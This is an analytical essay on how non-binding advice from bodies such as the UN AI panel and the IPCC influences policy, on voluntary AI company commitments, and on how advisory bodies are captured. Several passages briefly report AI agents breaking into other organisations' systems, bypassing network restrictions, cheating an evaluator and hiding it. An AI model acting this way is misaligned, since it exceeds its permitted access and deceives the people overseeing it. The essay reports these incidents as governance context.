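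Two thousand downloads is about ten for each UN member state. Ten would be plenty if they came from the officials drafting a law, but download counts do not distinguish those officials from students looking for a quotation. Devex's *World Bank data are we using it* notes that the counts also miss people who read a report without downloading it.

The length of UN reports probably doesn't help their advice change behaviour. Reports to the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council average about 11,300 words, a third more than the recommended limit.

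The UN's attempt to fix this is a small example of how advice can be weakened before it is acted on. The General Assembly passed a resolution on the problem, and the secretariat then examined more than 600 series of reports. In July 2026 a UN official told governments that most could stay as they were, according to a machine transcript of the UN's *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026). The secretariat thought it might combine reports in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and change their frequency or format in about 10 per cent. It expected to save about 700,000 words that year. If the UN still publishes 1,100 reports of average length, that is about 6 per cent of their total word count. New Zealand's delegate, speaking also for Canada and Australia, called this "a slow start".

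The review also proposed publishing download statistics for every report, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates*. This would at least make it easier to see which advice goes unread.

### Influence without citations

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of public policy, argued in the 1970s that officials seldom take a study and simply do what it recommends. Researchers who build on Weiss's work usually distinguish three kinds of use:

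- **Direct use** means applying a finding to a particular decision, as when a regulator adopts a safety test from a report.
- **Conceptual use** means that research gradually changes how people understand a problem, often after they have forgotten where the idea came from.
- **Symbolic use** means citing research to defend a decision already made, or to look well informed.

Advice can influence policy without being cited, mainly because of conceptual use, in which advice changes how officials think about a problem. An official who has absorbed an idea through briefings may never cite the report it came from. Laws also seldom have footnotes, and a government may prefer not to credit a foreign body for its policy.

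The OECD's definition of AI is part of a non-binding recommendation, but many governments have adopted it, according to K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025). The EU AI Act uses a very similar definition, which helps to determine which companies can be fined under the Act.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the definition of AI from the OECD through the EU to the UN panel's July report. He argues that successive versions have removed the people who design and train AI, and he expects policies based on the panel's work to overlook them too. He may be right about how officials will come to think, but a definition doesn't settle who is responsible. The EU AI Act uses similar wording and still puts extensive duties on the companies that provide AI systems.

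Citations do not prove that a report had influence. Norland's technology minister quoted a report on safety tests in three speeches without changing any developer's conduct. Researchers also cite reports to criticise them, and a ministry may add a citation after it has settled its policy.

Assigning credit is even harder when the same experts advise several bodies. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. In September 2026 he was also a member of the council that published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). One of that strategy's urgent objectives is resilience to AI crises. If the EU adopted this objective, the strategy, the safety report or the UN panel's work might have influenced the decision, but so might the fact that OpenAI agents had just broken into another company.

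### What makes advice usable

David Cash and co-authors studied efforts to connect science with environmental policy and in 2003 proposed three conditions for success. Advice needs salience, meaning it is relevant to a decision someone has to make. It needs credibility, meaning its evidence and reasoning are technically sound. It also needs legitimacy, meaning the people affected think the advisers worked fairly and considered different interests.

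Improving advice in one way often makes it worse in another. The UN panel has 40 members from every region, which should help its legitimacy in countries that have had little say over AI. But a large and varied group may take longer to agree, and a report on last year's models is less relevant to a regulator dealing with this year's. A small team of specialists inside a developer would have more current information, but foreign governments would have less reason to trust its advice.

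In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He thinks scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance these needs, and points to climate change and biodiversity as areas where a good balance has encouraged collective action.

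Advice also has to reach the people making decisions. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety discussions at the UN's first Global Dialogue. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks with no structured way to talk. They want a formal channel for the panel's evidence before next year's Dialogue. This would help with the early steps, though a diplomat who understands the evidence may still have instructions to oppose a rule.

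Readers can also misunderstand advice they take seriously. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 per cent. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported that members of the public in 24 countries took such terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intends. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem. Ministers may do better than the public, but AI assessments also have to describe uncertain risks to readers who are not scientists.

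### What climate reports have changed

In 2016 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues found that policy documents mentioned only 1.2 per cent of about 191,000 papers on climate change. This figure understates how much the research is used, because the IPCC reviews thousands of papers at a time, and an official who cites the IPCC doesn't name the individual papers behind its conclusions.

One IPCC report had an unusually clear path into law. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC published its report in October 2018. A week later the British government asked its statutory adviser, the Climate Change Committee, whether the country should change its long-term emissions target. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and in June Parliament wrote that target into law in place of the previous 80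 per cent cut.

The IPCC report had several advantages in Britain. Governments had asked for it, so it addressed a question they were already considering. Britain also had a climate law with a target that Parliament could amend, and an adviser whose job was to turn global findings into national recommendations. Large climate protests that spring probably helped too, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the IPCC.

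At the UN climate conference in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the findings of the same IPCC report. The final text instead welcomed the report's timely completion. Governments had approved the IPCC's summary of the report only two months earlier, so these four had accepted it as a summary of the science without accepting that they should act on it.

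These cases cannot show what would have happened without the IPCC, because every government received its report at the same time. Experiments with other kinds of advice have compared governments that received the advice with governments that did not. In an experiment covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues gave randomly chosen mayors research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. Advice alone can therefore change what governments do, at least when the measure is cheap and simple and benefits the government that adopts it.

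Organisations often fail to use good evidence, even from their own tests. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues followed 30 American cities that had run 73 experiments on their letters and other messages to residents. The cities later adopted the tested messages in 27 per cent of cases. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested a change to a message it already sent, while the strength of the evidence was a weak predictor.

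If the same is true of AI, a recommended test is more likely to be adopted in countries that already approve models before release, such as China. It is also harder to persuade countries to adopt a costly safety test than a tax letter, because the test delays a valuable product and much of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

### The first AI assessments

The UN panel's preliminary report has been widely distributed. Guterres told reporters at its launch that it was going to every government that morning, according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He urged governments not to wait, and said that what to do with the science was now "up to all of us". The panel presented its findings a few days later at the Global Dialogue, where officials from most of the world's governments could hear them.

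It is much harder to connect the panel's work with particular decisions. The panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents on 21 September 2026, the same day the Nordic leaders and their allies published their Call for control of frontier AI. The leaders must have agreed most of their text before the brief came out. The July report could have influenced them, but so could the incident and the public warnings from AI companies.

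*Who Can Say No?* describes how Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. By the end of July, the European Commission was already discussing the incidents with Anthropic. OpenAI's disclosure therefore seems to have prompted the search, well before the UN panel had published anything on the subject.

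The International AI Safety Report has been around for longer, and one way it has reached the law is through California. In 2025 a group of experts advising the state's governor cited it in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and used its division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The state legislature then referred to the group's work in the findings at the start of Senate Bill 53. A search of the law for only the international report's title would probably miss this connection.

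That is good evidence that the report's ideas spread, but weak evidence that they caused the law. In August 2024, five months before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, California's legislature had already passed a stricter AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. The report may have helped the experts organise and defend a compromise that the legislature was likely to seek anyway.

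The experience of an earlier UN advisory body on AI suggests that non-binding advice can influence governments. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Within days, governments agreed to create both, and they set them up a year later. Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the body, had been more pessimistic that February, when she told an audience in Dubai, "Whatever we do must be binding, otherwise it makes no sense", as TIME reported.

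The recommendations were easy to accept, however, because neither body has any power over governments. The example shows that governments will act on advice that requires them to give up little. A recommendation to delay the release of a profitable model would be a much better test of Artigas's claim.

### Promises to the White House

Companies also receive non-binding advice, and sometimes they publicly promise to follow it. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test their models, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

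Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored the answers separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but this can't be right. No company scored above two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21 per cent with 11 companies at zero.)

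Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them did not make models that produce either and got most of their points automatically. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum on information sharing because they belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there.

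Other scores may be too harsh. The researchers gave a zero when they found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons for not publishing how it protects its model weights. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. This is a weakness in the commitments as much as in the study, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing has kept its promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report publicly what they have done about each promise six months after making it.

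The scores also cannot show what the promises changed, because the study has no comparison with companies that did not sign and no scores from before July 2023. OpenAI had already asked outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so at least one of the practices behind its high score began before its promise. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices matched the commitments better from the start.

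This is the selection problem again, but here it would be easier to solve. Researchers could score the conduct of companies before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that did not sign over the same period. Wang and colleagues write that there is little evidence so far on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the UN panel similarly found that existing governance measures rarely include any test of their real-world effectiveness.

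### Promises made in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more demanding promises. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They would decide in advance which risks were intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Four more companies joined later.

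Whether a company has published a safety framework is easy to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

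The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, judged just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the companies met in Seoul, and nine other companies published their first one afterwards. Some of the nine might have done so anyway, but this is fairly good evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to write something down.

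The companies' frameworks were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Because the criteria did not come from the Seoul text, this score does not measure how many of their promises companies kept. It is also not comparable with the 53 per cent average in the White House study.

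| | White House commitments | Frameworks promised in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
| Companies scored | All 16 signatories | The 12 with frameworks |
| What the researchers scored | Public evidence of what companies did | The text of the frameworks |
| Source of the criteria | The commitments themselves | Risk management in other industries |
| Median score | 50% | 18% |
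| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

Low scores are not surprising, because aviation had decades to develop its methods. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore do much better on paper without inventing anything. Putting those commitments into practice would be harder, and a company with less capable models may find it easy to publish strict rules that it does not expect to need.

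The frameworks were especially weak on loss of control over AI systems. The median score for measures against it was 6 per cent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had bypassed network restrictions during testing, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. A better framework could have committed the company in advance to specific safeguards and a specific response, though it might not have prevented these incidents.

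### Commitments that companies can rewrite

Some companies have since weakened their frameworks. Google DeepMind had defined one warning level partly through the example of AI that doubled the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework referred only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which makes it much harder for outsiders to tell when a model has reached that level. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

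Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the companies had promised in Seoul to explain publicly any change of approach and the reasons for it.

Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause promise. This met the part of the Seoul commitments that calls for explanation, but the decision is difficult to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks remain too high. If Anthropic believed that its competitors would carry on regardless, the Seoul promise had given it little confidence that they would stop.

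Several frameworks make this problem worse by measuring a company's risks against those of its competitors. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can argue that its own weak safeguards add little danger. Every company could then lower its standards without breaking its framework. It is reasonable to object that a company that sticks to a fixed limit may lose business to a less careful one without making anyone safer, but that is a reason to set a common rule rather than let each company adjust its own.

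*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that developers define the risks, choose the tests and revise the commitments themselves, and that no forum requires them to justify their decisions. It also notes that several developers have delayed or restricted models because of their own test results. Voluntary frameworks can evidently influence a company's decisions, particularly when managers already want to be careful.

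The law now gives some of these promises more force. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply the AI Office with a framework that meets set criteria. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine could make companies take their promises more seriously, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, for example by writing only that they "may consider" a pause, which would be hard to violate.

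## How advisory bodies are captured

A developer that expects a safety promise to cost it money can word the promise loosely, but it can also try to influence the experts who tell governments what to demand. "Advisory capture" is not an established term, but it is a convenient name for two related problems. In the first, advisers come to serve the companies or governments they should judge. In the second, the advice is honest, but a government or company uses it as a substitute for action.

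### From captured regulators to captured advisers

Most theory about capture concerns regulators. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, for example by using licences to keep out competitors. OECD (2017) uses the wider term "policy capture" for public decisions that repeatedly favour a particular interest over the public interest. Advisers don't make the decisions, so capturing them can change only what officials believe and what they can defend in public.

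An 1892 letter by Richard Olney is still one of the best descriptions of supervision as a substitute for action. Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

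An advisory panel can serve the same purpose. Suppose Norland's legislature is about to require safety tests for AI models. The technology minister appoints a panel to study the question for 18 months, and the bill lapses. The developers have avoided the tests, even though the panel's report may be excellent and none of its members has done anything wrong. This goes further than the symbolic use of research, because the panel has changed the decision as well as helping to justify it.

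### What it takes to show capture

Scholars have quoted Olney's letter for decades as proof that the railways controlled the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one lawyer expected. They think people diagnose capture far too easily, and they ask for evidence of three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong
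- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to explain a good part of the shift.

They compare a typical accusation of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The son is a reasonable suspect, but the quarrel is not enough to convict him. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished American airline regulator, the closest case to meeting their standard, but even there they find deliberate action hard to establish.

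The painkiller Vioxx shows how difficult the last step is. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because of heart risks, and Heims (2023), in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, recounts how quickly British politicians and journalists blamed capture. In February 2005 an American advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market. The New York Times found that ten of the 32 members had recently consulted for makers of such painkillers and had voted nine to one for its return. Without them, the committee would have voted 14 to 8 against its return.

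That voting record strongly suggests capture, but drug companies may simply hire doctors who already think well of their drugs. The case also seems to have been unusual. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of the same agency's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. They found only a weak link between members' financial conflicts and their votes, and excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the result of any meeting.

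Outsiders can often check an advisory body for capture by comparing its advice with the evidence the advisers had. It is harder to show that a government used advice as a substitute for action, because that requires knowing what the government would have done without the advice. Norland's bill, for example, might have failed even without it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new system, while weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. An advisory panel that lost some of its sharpest findings to outside pressure could still be well worth keeping.

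### What experts report about American AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American policy for general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts from Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most.

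| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings and at social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or work with researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information about their models | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
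| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The counts show how often experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the study covered one country's policy rather than international bodies. Still, agenda-setting, academic capture and information management all influence what people know and which questions they ask. An advisory body has little to offer besides information and questions, so it is probably more exposed to these channels than a legislature is.

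Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. When they worried about capture, they mostly expected weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. Interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation. The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to meet when there is so little agreement about the public interest.

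### Members, money and careers

People who choose the members of an advisory body can often predict its advice. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) reports that more than 75,000 outside experts sit on over a thousand US federal advisory committees. The law requires a fair balance of viewpoints, but the paper notes that researchers know little about whether committees achieve it. *Twisted Advice*, an older report from the American consumer group CSPI, argued that people with industry ties dominated many of the committees that gave policy advice. Even with a balance rule, someone has to decide which viewpoints to balance. A committee with one member from each of ten AI companies could be balanced between the companies and still have nobody who wanted to delay a release.

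Industry money may affect experts' conclusions even when they all read the same evidence. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. Review authors do much the same job as an advisory panel. The companies may have paid people who already agreed with them, but officials who relied on those reviews would have been misled either way.

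The prospect of a later job in industry may also influence advisers. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be highly sought after by industry, and another said that few credible experts on AI policy would rule out working for a company after leaving government. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act. Others thought such moves were not yet a major problem. Career ties are hard to regulate because declarations of interests do not cover hopes of future employment.

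### Data and a shared outlook

Advisers who depend on companies for data can reach the wrong conclusion even if they are unbiased. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues looked at 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. From the medical journals, it appeared that 94 per cent of the trials had positive results. The regulator, which had the right to see every trial, judged 51 per cent positive.

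The UN's scientific panel on AI may only review existing research, so, like a journal reader, it depends on what others publish. Maria Ressa, one of its co-chairs, complained in July that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world while everyone else "gets what they choose to share", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, yet bases many of its claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them.

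Companies can also benefit when experts share their outlook, without asking for anything. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking with a group at an academic conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. A more public example is the article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which has 17 authors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of them, including a vice president at Meta, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose.

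The UN's earlier advisory body on AI had people from industry among its 39 members. Its interim report recommended making different countries' rules "interoperable". Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, asked what this would achieve apart from making life more predictable for multinational companies. The question is fair, but small countries might also want compatible rules so that they can share the cost of testing. A shared outlook with industry can make advice worse, though it often doesn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires deliberate action by the industry.

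### How governments edit climate summaries

The IPCC lets governments control the final wording of its most widely read documents, the summaries for policymakers. Scientists write the full reports, which run to thousands of pages. Governments then approve each summary line by line, usually over about a week.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how governments approve an IPCC summary. They agree on the outline before the report's authors start, and send written comments on the drafts. At the final meeting, delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence with the authors present. If a government objects, the authors suggest other wording. If that fails, the chair sends those who disagree to a short informal discussion or to a longer meeting led by two neutral delegates. A sentence passes once nobody objects. If they cannot agree, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote,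 or the governments can delete the sentence.

The authors have some power of their own. The summary must match the full report, and changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

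*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts of eight summaries from 2007, 2013 and 2014 with the final versions to measure what governments changed. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent, but some politically sensitive passages shrank or disappeared.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final summary |
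|---|---|---|
| Apparent slowdown in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions over time and climate targets (2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions (2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the objective of the UN climate convention (2014) | 156 | 0 |

The 2014 summary on cutting emissions also lost charts that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and De Pryck explains that several did not want a summary that could affect the talks. Anyone arguing about which countries should cut emissions the most could have used them.

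Objections did not always succeed. *Changing climate change* reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil resisted the passage on total emissions over time, which implies a fixed budget for all future emissions. It was reportedly the last part of the 2013 summary to be approved. The authors had expected trouble and prepared their evidence carefully, and the passage ended up nearly twice as long.

Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to one 2014 summary. The authors had made 598 of them before the meeting, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes made at the meeting more often concerned policy relevance or added examples. Christopher Field, a co-author of the study, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary, which is one reason to treat the findings with caution. He told Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the approval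 process was "a little jewel". The team's word counts are more reliable than its judgments about the purpose of each change, but they don't show whether a passage was weakened as it grew longer. The study also could not count sentences that the authors left out of the draft because they expected objections, and De Pryck thinks such self-censorship happens.

The missing emissions charts come close to meeting the three-part test. The full report contained the information, and governments deliberately removed it from the summary to protect their negotiating positions. But this looks like weak capture, because most of the science survived and the full reports remained public. Governments have continued to apply pressure. Saudi Arabia blocked a line calling fossil fuels the root cause of climate change from the summary published in 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced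 the Final Text*. Merner (2025), in *Delays and Disagreements*, saw delegates weaken scientific language at a planning meeting in Hangzhou.

In return, the IPCC gets governments' attention and some commitment to its findings. Geden et al. (2025) argue that part of the value is in the discussions, which build a shared understanding. But the commitment can be weak. After approving the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States asked the IPCC to record that approving it did not mean endorsing all the findings.

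### How independent is the UN's AI panel?

The UN panel deliberately avoids this procedure. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, said in July that people who had seen the wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy separate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed pairing an expert committee with a council of 40 member states, which would have given governments a larger role. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had warned that too much entanglement with the UN could slow or compromise an independent scientific report.

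Panels can weaken their own conclusions even without governments involved. Ressa said getting 40 scientists to agree pushes a text towards the centre, and called the result "the minimum we all agree on". The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) states that no member has to endorse every point, but Tucker and colleagues complain that it doesn't show where members disagreed.

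Governments have more influence over who joins. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before governments appointed the 40 members. Inquirer reports that the United States objected to "the nontransparent way" they were chosen. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes a Ukrainian complaint that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest.

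The limit of two members per nationality or affiliation prevents any one government or company from filling the panel. However, it does not limit the total number of members from industry, and a member's nationality can differ from their employer's. According to biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, six members hold posts at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Multiverse Computing, Salesforce and Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI. Four of the six work for American companies or their subsidiaries but are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy.

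Members must keep disclosing their interests throughout their terms, but in July Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations for individual members. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions. The UN General Assembly requires voluntary contributions to be public and allows companies to make them.

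In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie through a donor is more distant than a salary from Meta, and neither shows that anyone changed a finding. Tucker and colleagues say the gaps they found are not evidence of capture. The panel's warnings about weak safeguards and concentrated power are also awkward for the largest developers. The choice of topics is a more plausible concern. Tucker and colleagues think the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of some prominent members, and that the report gives too little space to the harms of existing systems. The emphasis may be right, but the panel has not explained how it chose its topics.

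### Companies at the table

Companies took part in both of the year's main AI meetings. Businesses and others sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to the United Nations (2026). In Paris, companies signed the declaration alongside governments.

Participation gives companies a chance to influence a text but doesn't show that they captured it. The Paris Declaration's wording on outside evaluation is loose, but one would expect that of any voluntary text, because a company can refuse to sign a promise it dislikes. An earlier draft with a stricter clause, and a record of a company asking governments to weaken it, would be much better evidence of capture. The declaration would become a substitute for action if governments cited it as a reason not to legislate. President Macron's call to tie market access to it suggests that he, at least, doesn't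 intend to use it that way.

There is also a good argument for inviting companies. von Knebel notes that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks. A panel without them might recommend a test that doesn't work, or miss a danger that engineers in the field know well. But von Knebel also warns of informational capture, which happens if private companies become the only judges of what regulators need to know. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency hearing where experts from an exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited their company.

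An advisory body can use companies' knowledge without letting them write its conclusions. American air accident investigators ask the manufacturer to help establish the facts of a crash, but exclude it from the analysis of the cause. An AI panel could ask a developer's engineers to explain an incident and correct technical errors, then draft its findings without them. The UN panel gives companies a larger role by including their employees as full members.

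### Whether binding powers increase the risk

A body that can give orders is more worth capturing than one that can only advise. Suppose a delay would cost a developer €1 billion, and lobbying lowers the chance that an international body calls for it by 10 percentage points. The lobbying is worth €100 million to the developer if the body's decisions are binding, but only €10 million if they are recommendations that governments follow one time in ten.

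*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens, as well as from AI companies.

Companies have worked hard to influence bodies that could only advise. In 2000 an expert committee used the tobacco industry's internal documents to show that cigarette companies had spent years trying to undermine the WHO, which had no binding rules on tobacco at the time. The companies had secretly paid supposedly independent experts and tried to turn other UN agencies against the WHO. When governments adopted a tobacco treaty in 2003, they included a duty to protect health policy from the industry's interests. This gave them a legal reason to limit their dealings with the companies, which the WHO's advice had not done.

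Binding bodies can also have stronger defences against capture. If a body has to publish its reasons and a court can overturn its decisions, the same lobbying might change the developer's chances by only 2 percentage points. The lobbying would then be worth €20 million, more than in the advisory case but much less than €100 million. These figures are invented, and good comparisons between similar binding and advisory bodies are scarce.

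Binding powers probably make advice less useful as a substitute for action, because a body that can order a test does not have to wait for a government to respond. This only works if the body can use its powers in practice. Courts had already limited what the railway commission could do when Olney called its supervision nominal.

### Which safeguards work

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the most common safeguard, but it does little by itself. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. In Lurie's study of drug committees, at least one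 member disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of meetings, but only about 1 per cent of members stood aside.

Disclosure is more useful when someone has to act on it. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw. Both measures would cost little, and the panel already collects information on members' interests.

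The evidence for independent funding is better, though most of it comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Government money can come with its own conditions, so Tucker and colleagues suggest that donors pay into a common pool instead of funding particular work. Pooling would not remove career ties or a shared outlook.

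An AI panel would probably gain most from guaranteed access to data. The antidepressant trials show how different the evidence can look to someone with a right to see all of it. An international panel could not create that right itself, so governments would have to pass laws requiring developers to hand over test results, or let an authority that already has access, such as the EU's AI Office, share what it finds. Some of the evidence could not be made public, because company secrets and dangerous details would still need protection.

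Publishing dissent is easy, but there is little evidence that it protects against capture. The IPCC allows footnotes that record disagreement, but De Pryck reports that governments dislike being named in them and usually prefer to have their disagreement recorded in the minutes of the meeting. Scientists on the UN's AI panel might be more willing to be named, although a member who hopes to work for a developer could stay quiet. Publishing drafts might reveal more. Mach and colleagues were able to count what governments removed from the climate summaries only because they had the earlier versions.

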